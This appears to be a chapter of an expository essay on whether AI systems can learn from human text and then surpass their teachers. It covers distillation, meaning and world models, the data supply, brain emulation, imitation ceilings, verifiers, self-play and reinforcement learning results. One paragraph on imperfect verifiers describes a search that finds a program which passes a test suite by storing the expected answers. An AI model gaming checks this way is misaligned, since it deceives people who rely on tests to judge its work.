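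*Distillation* transfers ability from a teacher model to a student model. Developers run both on the same text and adjust the student until its probabilities match the teacher's. In the example above, the text supplies only the word "melted". A good teacher might give "melted" 0.70, "sizzled" 0.25 and "sang" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "sizzled" was a reasonable continuation. If *q* is the teacher's probability for each word and *p* is the student's, the loss is −Σ *q* ln *p*, summed over the vocabulary. A simpler version trains the student on answers the teacher generates.

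A smaller model distilled from a larger one usually performs somewhat worse, but it costs much less to run. Once a developer has paid for one capable model, it can copy the file in minutes or distil it into a cheaper model, so the expensive part of transferring knowledge from people to machines needs to happen only once. Each new doctor, by contrast, spends years learning what older doctors already know.

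### What the records leave out

Pretraining can copy only what affects the text. A machine learning paper might report which setting the researchers used and what score they got. It probably won't mention the settings that failed, the odd graph that made someone suspect a bug, or why they dropped a promising idea after two days. A model trained on such papers may answer questions about a field's published results better than any one person could and still be poor at judging what to try next.

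Tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, is only part of what is missing. People could have written down much of the missing material but had no reason to. Some people do record it, in bug reports, online forums and the version histories of software projects, and a company can collect more from its own staff. AI companies are well placed to do this because their researchers do most of their work on computers and leave drafts, messages and logs of failed experiments. The physical skills of a surgeon or a plumber are harder to collect.

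### The octopus on the cable

A more radical objection is that text can't transfer the meaning even of what it records. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define *form* as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between a form and what someone uses it to communicate, which concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out from its form what the person is communicating. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because text contains only form.

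Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends back "Cool idea, great job!", a reply that followed similar messages in the past. Later, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave the same emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

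Part of this argument depends on what counts as meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if we assume that only causal or informational links to the world can give an internal state its content. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. Text-only models may lack reference and still have something like sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers mapped a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images, and could then find the right visual concept from the language model's representations alone. The researchers had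 to supply the mapping, so this doesn't show that the language model could pick out a coconut, but it does suggest that people's writing about things preserves much of the structure that a vision model finds in pictures of them.

The bootstrapping argument can leave the definition of meaning open, because it needs machines that do the work. It would be weakened if Bender and Koller were right that the octopus will fail whenever a task requires connecting words with the world. Their prediction has done badly as a forecast about chatbots, since current ones answer the bear question sensibly. But these chatbots have read a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, also point out that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, because developers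 train them on people's judgments of their answers as well. So the success of chatbots doesn't refute the claim about pure text. For premise (1), though, it hardly matters whether more text or the other training made the difference, as long as people could supply it.

Tests of *entity tracking* are a little cleaner. The model reads which objects are in which boxes, then a series of moves, and has to say what each box contains at the end. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that pure-text models with up to 175 billion weights failed this task completely. GPT-3.5, which had specialised training on code, was the first to succeed. The 2026 paper reports that models with under a billion weights can track entities in natural stories better than people can. If that result is right, the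 earlier failures were due more to the task or the training than to a limit on what text can teach.

Cheng and Cotterell have proved that some limit exists. Let *M* be what a speaker means, *U* the words, and *C* the context, such as who is present and what has just happened. *H*(*M* | *U*) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when you know the words, and it has two parts:

*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

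The term *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains even for someone who heard the words in context. *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*) is the uncertainty that the context would resolve but the words alone can't. Cheng and Cotterell use this to derive an upper bound on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words, even if it has learned perfectly from unlimited text.

One test of the bound used Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so a line may amount to "have chewing gum?", while the viewer can see who is asking whom. According to the theory, a model given only the subtitle line can name the pronoun correctly at most about 93% of the time. A simple rule, giving the pronoun if it is in the line and otherwise guessing "I", is right 85% of the time, and six models with 2 to 14 billion weights did not do considerably better. Larger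 models might get closer to the bound.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because text can also supply context. Someone who reads the whole script, including the stage directions, will work out what many of the pronouns refer to, and a chatbot that has read forty pages of a user's project has much more context than one given a single line. A model still can't recover context that nobody put into words or showed it in some other form.

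### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it represents what its text is about. They usually start with a *probe*, a simple program for reading some fact from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the causal gap. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) therefore follows a stricter definition, under which a model has a *world model* only if researchers can recover a relevant property of the world from its activations and those activations contribute causally to its predictions.

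The clearest example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. *From Tokens to States* (2026) recounts that a probe can read the position of the pieces from the model's activations with over 99% accuracy. When researchers changed the activations to encode a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) cites this result as early evidence that models use such representations to make predictions. The change worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model can't simply have been recalling games from its training.

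For ordinary language the evidence is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes on Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names with an *R*² of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. They took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same test on *static word vectors*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. He averaged the vectors for the words in each place's name and got an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59, with no network processing the name. The names of towns in Peru often appear near words like "Andes" and "Quechua", and these associations alone provide much of the information needed to estimate where the towns are.

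Llama-2 still did much better, but Barenholtz found that its advantage lay mostly in putting places in the right country and historical figures in the right century. Within a country or a century, both methods ordered the places or figures poorly. So these probes are weak evidence for an internal map or timeline. His comparison doesn't cover causal experiments like the Othello one.

Such experiments do exist for facts. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They run it again with noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer predicts "Paris". Then they copy one saved component into the noisy run and measure how much of the answer comes back:

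effect = (*P*patched − *P*noisy) / (*P*clean − *P*noisy)

If the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.7 after the patch, the effect is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so that component carries most of the information needed for the answer. Meng and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2022 and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, found that facts of this kind are often stored in particular blocks in a model's middle layers. These facts are something like stored knowledge, though an association between a tower and a city is much less than a working model of Paris.

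There are also clear failures. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) lists studies in which language models lost track of changing situations or broke down when researchers altered the structure of a problem. In one, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The model gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and it performed much worse when forced to take detours.

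The Othello and taxi models both learned in much the same way, from sequences of moves with no picture of the board or the city, but the Othello model formed a far better internal model. This suggests that prediction can teach more than form, but that good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world. The taxi result is more worrying for a machine that is supposed to design other machines, because design work consists largely of departing from familiar solutions, as a detour departs from the usual route.

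### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text good enough for training at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would start training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen sooner if they *overtrained* their models, which means using more text than is efficient for a model's size to get a small model that is cheap to run.

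The first of those years has now arrived. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes pretraining at the frontier as moving from a shortage of compute to a shortage of text. It measures the shortage by the ratio

α = text available / text that the available compute could best use.

Earlier work on scaling found that a hundred times as much compute calls for about ten times as much text. If α is 1 today, it will fall to about 0.1 after a hundredfold increase in compute. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the benefit shrinks after a few passes. Researchers are also studying how to get more out of limited text, in papers such as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026).

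It is less clear that anyone has run out of text. The paper on data-bound scaling cites the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues for its claim of a shortage. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, also warns of "peak data", but with the same range of years, 2026 to 2032. These look like repetitions of one estimate rather than independent evidence for it. The leading companies rarely disclose how much text they use.

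Villalobos and colleagues suggested that progress could continue with machine-made text, with training on other kinds of data that are more plentiful, or with methods that learn more from each token. There must be a lot of room for more efficient learning, at least in principle. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words while growing up, about a millionth of the estimated stock. (Lenat and Feigenbaum would have replied that evolution gave the child a head start.)

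In any case, the limit applies only to further transfer, since models keep what they have already learned when new text runs out. The shortage matters for premise (1) only if present models don't know enough to start improving AI systems, in which case the premise would be harder to meet by pretraining alone.

### Copying the brain itself

Brain emulation would avoid the limits of text by copying the brain that produced it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far less information than the brain behind it. They call such a model a *simulation* because it matches the original's outputs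 without having the same internal causes, whereas an *emulation* also reproduces those causes at some chosen level of detail.

To emulate a brain, researchers would first record its activity while it is alive, to find out how its neurons behave. Then they would preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Finally, a computer would run equations for all the neurons, passing signals along their connections, and researchers would check its output against the recordings.

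Researchers finished the first connectome, for a roundworm with 302 neurons, in 1986. The largest today, for a male fruit fly, has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Unlike the best-known earlier map of a female fly's brain, it includes the nerve cord that controls the body. A map of a zebrafish larva's whole brain is nearly as large, with about 140,000 neurons. Janelia, the American research campus involved in both projects, put proofreading the fish map at about 35 person-years. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

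Simulations of the fly's connectome have had some success. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the emulation report, and his colleagues published a model of the female fly's brain that treats each neuron as a very simple unit and sets the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. It correctly predicted which neurons take part in behaviours such as feeding and grooming. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected such a model to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives the earlier, bodiless model an accuracy of 95% at predicting motor behaviour, which is much less than reproducing 95% of what a fly does. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for the brain but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. Sceptics cited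 in Improve the News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer* objected that the brain scan lacked important motor neurons and that the model can't learn or remember. The new male connectome should help with the missing motor neurons, but it won't help with learning.

The worm is a better guide to how much a wiring diagram leaves out. Researchers have had its connectome for forty years, but their models reproduce only certain behaviours. Electron microscopy shows that two neurons connect but reveals little about the chemistry of the connection, including whether a signal makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. If each of twenty connections could have either effect, one diagram would fit 2²⁰ circuits, or about a million. Researchers can often infer the effect from the type of neuron, but they also need to know how strong each connection is, how it changes with experience,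 and how hormones and other chemicals adjust whole regions at once. Recording every neuron's activity would narrow the possibilities, but nobody has yet recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mammals this seems likely to remain extremely difficult.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team filled in the details from databases of cell types and connections, so the model is not a copy of any particular mouse. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises a review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, which concludes that measurement is the main barrier to copying a human brain. Stanford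 researchers want to build a digital twin of the human brain by training a model on data they plan to collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Such a model might be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

Forecasts for mapping and emulating brains differ widely. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that better microscopy and automatic tracing have cut this to about five years and $100 million, and predicts the first human emulation within a few decades. Januszewski and Jain, whose team builds some of those tracing tools, still describe modelling the human brain as out of reach.

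If emulation worked, it would provide a designer for bootstrapping with all the abilities that text leaves out. An emulated AI researcher would keep her hunches about which experiment to try, even those she couldn't explain. Her employer could make a hundred copies and run each at ten times human speed, getting a thousand years of thinking done in a year. But the hardware would be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a brain with 86 billion of them would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. The best current chips have 288 gigabytes each, so one person would need about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, and the hundred copies up to 900,000. Language models are already much cheaper to copy and run, so emulation would be attractive mainly for the quality of what it copies.

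### How far the first premise is met

The case for premise (1) rests on pretraining, since emulation has so far contributed nothing to it and hand-written knowledge has contributed little. Pretrained models have improved quickly on broad tests. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly that year. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to the 89.8% that Hendrycks's team estimated for human experts. The leading models have since done so well that the exam is no longer useful for comparing them.

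An exam like this mostly covers recorded knowledge, which is what pretraining copies best. Premise (1) is very well supported for that kind of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted a machine that knew enough to learn by reading, and developers now have one, although it also got its initial knowledge by reading.

But the premise requires enough ability to begin improving AI systems, and an exam can't show whether a model has it. A model may know every published method and still choose badly between them, or may handle the usual case and fail at the first departure from it. These weaknesses probably shrink as models improve, but it's hard to say how quickly, because nobody has a good measure of the judgment that experienced researchers have and never write down. Developers can try to record more of that judgment, and they can also let the model acquire it the way the researchers did, by trying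 things and seeing what works.

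## Whether a learner can surpass its teachers

Premise (2), that a machine can surpass its teachers, conflicts with an old intuition that nothing can make something greater than itself. If a machine gets its intelligence from people, it seems that it can have at most as much as they do. Most things people make in their own image fit this pattern, as Kevin Kelly notes in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. Puppets can't breathe, and statues don't reproduce.

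Kelly's main counterexample is evolution. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet over four billion years it has turned the descendants of single cells into animals that can think. He calls this "up-creation". People have done something similar with chess. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, though its programmers couldn't have beaten him themselves. But Kelly doubted that people could do it for minds in general. A frog can't design a mind better than a frog's, and people may also fall below the threshold needed to design a mind greater than their own, even though they can imagine one.

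Evolution doesn't require parents to know which of their offspring are better. Predators, disease and hunger select among the offspring, so every generation brings in information from the environment about what works. A machine that only copies its teachers gets no comparable information.

### Why copying has a ceiling

Suppose 70% of the people who write about some medical question get it right, and the other 30% repeat the same myth. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 has an average prediction loss of

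−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

If the model raised that probability to 0.9, its loss would rise to about 0.76, because it would predict the myth too rarely. Training therefore pushes the probability back towards 0.7.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. Suppose *k* experts each contribute an equal share of the answers to every question. A perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected score *R* is also an average:

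*R*(imitator) = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the imitator can't outscore the best expert.

The equal shares matter because, in practice, doctors write most of the medical text and lawyers write most of the legal text. An imitator of both can therefore be good at both medicine and law, which few people are.

Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023. Anyone with a computer can multiply two enormous primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. To predict that text perfectly, a model would have to factor the product, which the writer probably couldn't do. Similarly, the results section of a paper reports what an experiment found, and the researchers ran the experiment because they couldn't predict the outcome. Perfect prediction of human text would therefore require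 far more than human ability, but training stops well short of perfection, and a model usually has easier ways to reduce its loss than learning to factor enormous numbers.

### Pooling many teachers

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

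If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, 101 of them are no better than one. And if their mistakes are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time, because each adviser is more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

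A language model can hold a vote of this kind among the people it imitates. When it generates text, a setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how strongly it favours the likeliest option. In the usual form, it raises each probability *p* to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model in the medical example gives the right answer 70% of the time. At 0.5, the figure is

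0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84,

and near zero, the model practically always gives the right answer. It has learned nothing more about medicine, but it now outperforms the typical writer it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can surpass the players it learns from. They trained models with 50 million weights on lists of moves from Lichess games, without giving them a board or the rules. For each model, they used only games between players below a maximum rating. They then estimated the models' ratings from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both had ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

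Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. A weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder. Players blunder in different ways, so the good move is often still the most common one.

This probably also explains the failure at 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the games that included stronger players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Stronger players are more likely to all lack the same thing, which a vote among them can't supply.

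Pooling helps more when the teachers know different things. Suppose ten experts each know one of ten fields perfectly and guess at random elsewhere, and every question has ten possible answers. Each expert scores 19% over all ten fields. Their pooled answers give the right option a probability of 0.19 and each wrong option only 0.09, because the guesses are spread evenly across the options, so a model that always picks the most likely option scores 100%.

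So a model can surpass each of its teachers by imitation alone, provided that it doesn't sample from its unmodified predictions. This meets premise (2) in a weak sense. But pooling can't help where nobody knows the answer or where most people are wrong in the same way, and much unsolved research is like this. Zhang and colleagues caution that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

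### Finding answers that no teacher had

A machine can do better with a verifier than with a vote, because a verifier can accept a right answer even if it is very unusual. Verifiers are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

The *cap set* problem is a good example. Take all 3⁸ = 6,561 points with eight coordinates, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The problem is to choose as many as possible without any three lying on a line. (Lines wrap around the edges, so any two points determine exactly one third point.) There are far too many possible selections to try them all, but a computer can check that no three of 512 given points lie on a line in well under a second. It takes each of the 130,816 pairs, works out the third point on the pair's line, and checks whether that point is in the set.

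In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a valid set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496. A language model wrote short programs for building such sets. A second program ran them, rejected invalid sets and scored the rest by size. The language model then wrote variations on the best programs. Most of the programs it wrote were useless, but the second program filtered them out.

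If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, 5,000 attempts produce at least one success 99.3% of the time. A developer needs a verifier to find that success among thousands of failures. The developer can then also train the model on its successes, which raises *p* and puts harder problems within reach.

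In mathematics, a verifier can check whole proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people and machines can write proofs precisely enough for a small, well-tested program to check every step. In an early research result of this kind, in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, resolved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was in Lean, so nobody had to trust either system's judgment of its own work. A proof in ordinary prose deserves less confidence until independent mathematicians have checked it, because a language model can write a wrong proof as fluently as a correct one.

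Lean's checker confirms that a proof's conclusion follows, but people must still judge whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant and whether the result is new or interesting. Solving an open problem does not show that a machine is better than the best mathematicians, because many open problems on long lists have had little attention. It does show that a machine can produce correct mathematics that was not in its training text, which the imitation ceiling would rule out.

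Most work has no verifier as good as Lean. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own opinion of its answers at the bottom. They observe that systems using higher-ranked signals have shown stronger self-improvement. Near the bottom, models that try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail, and sometimes make their answers worse. In one study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, revising a draft improved its fluency and style more than its faithfulness to the original.

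An imperfect verifier can also be worse than it looks, because a search finds wrong answers that pass. If a test suite checks a sorting program on ten lists, a program that stores the ten sorted lists will pass. A person would rarely write such a program by accident, but a system that tries thousands of programs and keeps whatever passes may well find one.

### Learning from experience

Go provides the clearest case of a machine that surpassed people without copying them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random play, and trained on no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games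 to 0.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. This search produces better move probabilities than the network does alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to those from the search and its estimate of the winner is closer to the game's actual result. The next search starts from better probabilities, so its results are better too.

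DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. It was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the network that learned from self-play soon became the stronger player. So human knowledge was unnecessary in Go and may have been a handicap.

Learning without human examples is harder in language than in Go. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, and every finished game has a winner. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, thousands of times in a row. If it started with random tokens, it would practically never write a correct proof, so a proof checker would give it nothing to learn from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mention this as one of the main differences between Go and language. After pretraining, some of a language model's attempts succeed. For language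 models, at least, learning from experience has to build on knowledge copied from humans, as the bootstrapping argument assumes.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, expect a lot from this combination. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running short as a source of new ability, and that future systems will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more using a proof checker. Outside mathematics, they suggest basing rewards on measurements such as a user's heart rate, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

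Such measurements come from the world, so a system that learns from them isn't limited to what people already believe. But they are slow and noisy compared with the result of a Go game. A tutoring system might wait months for one set of exam results, and then have no easy way to tell which lessons helped.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers already use reinforcement learning on a large scale for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches language models to solve problems they could not solve before, or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

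Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called *pass@k*, in which a model attempts a problem *k* times and passes if at least one attempt is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt passes 1% of the time at *k* = 1, but about 92% of the time at *k* = 256. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly indicates which problems it can solve at all.

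In one of their experiments, they took Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with about 7 billion weights, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
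| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's reliability on new problems, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models with up to 32 billion weights, and in programming and visual reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the original model could solve 23 problems and the trained model 19 when both had enough attempts. The original model could also solve all 19 of those problems.

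Lucky guesses could explain this, so the researchers checked the reasoning in solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The original model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it might have generated them without the training. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

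The training method helps to explain the result. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt *i* receives an *advantage*

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (In practice, the denominator includes a small constant so that it can't be zero.) Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1% chance per attempt and eight attempts, this happens 92% of the time. The hardest problems therefore contribute least.

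Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems just inside and just outside a model's reach, and trained the model on worked solutions to 20 of them. They then applied reinforcement learning to a mix of easy and hard problems, and ran the whole procedure three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a few examples can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the examples came from a teacher, so the result is weak evidence that a model can surpass its teachers on its own.

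A smaller experiment separates what a model already knows from what it learns by trial. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. Some gave a starting value and asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers taught one copy of a small model to reason forwards, another to reason backwards, and a third to pick a direction at random. All three initially solved about 80% of short puzzles.

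After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%. Neither discovered the method it lacked. The third model reached at least 95% because it learned which method to use for which puzzle. The models also got better at carrying out the methods they knew if the training puzzles were harder than the earlier ones.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning does teach models something new, which is how to combine skills. They taught a model operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model learned to solve longer combinations than it had practised, and the skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations it already knew. Reinforcement learning on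 single operations didn't have this effect. Yuan and colleagues also think the pass@*k* results are misleading because they hold only for tasks on which the original model already does well when given many attempts, which leaves little room for improvement.

*Composition-RL* (2026) reports similar gains in ordinary mathematics. The researchers trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate skills often didn't help with problems that combined them. A model trained on both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials did no better at problems that needed both. On problems that required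 a different kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

These results are easier to reconcile than the two sides suggest. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. In one sense, training only sharpened what was there, since the model could already do every step, but it can now solve a problem that it practically couldn't solve before.

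Much of mathematics and engineering consists of long combinations of known steps, so sharpening could improve a model considerably in these fields. It would help less with a problem that needs an idea the model has no tendency to try, like the backwards method in the puzzles. All of these experiments used fairly small models and much less training than the leading companies can afford. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training would change the result.

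In any case, they compare a model with its own earlier self, while premise (2) compares it with people. A pretrained model that produces one excellent proof in a thousand attempts could surpass its teachers if further training merely made it produce such proofs every time. So a bound set by the pretrained model needn't be a bound set by its human sources.

### Learning from unchecked output

When developers train each new model on text written by the previous one, small errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. A model's ability to write good text is therefore not enough to give developers an unlimited supply of training data.

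A bell curve is the simplest example. We can draw 100 random numbers from one, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and then repeat the process with each new curve. The fitted curve is a little too narrow on average, because the method measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, and this is never larger than their spread around the true centre. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/100 = 0.99, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias, but most runs still shrink, while a few grow wide enough to keep the average variance constant.

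Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that language models degrade in a similar way and called it *model collapse*. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new training text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated this several times. Rare material tends to disappear first, because a sample may not contain it and the next model then can't learn it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

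Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. In their simplest mathematical case, fitting a line to noisy data, the test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each generation's data replaces the last. If the new data is added to all the earlier data, the error after *n* rounds is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

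times the error of the first round, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64. They found the same contrast with language models and with models that generate images and molecules. Developers have little reason to delete their original text, so collapse is mostly avoidable. But this only prevents the models from getting worse. An error that stays below 1.64 times its original size is no help to anyone who wants each generation to be better than the last.

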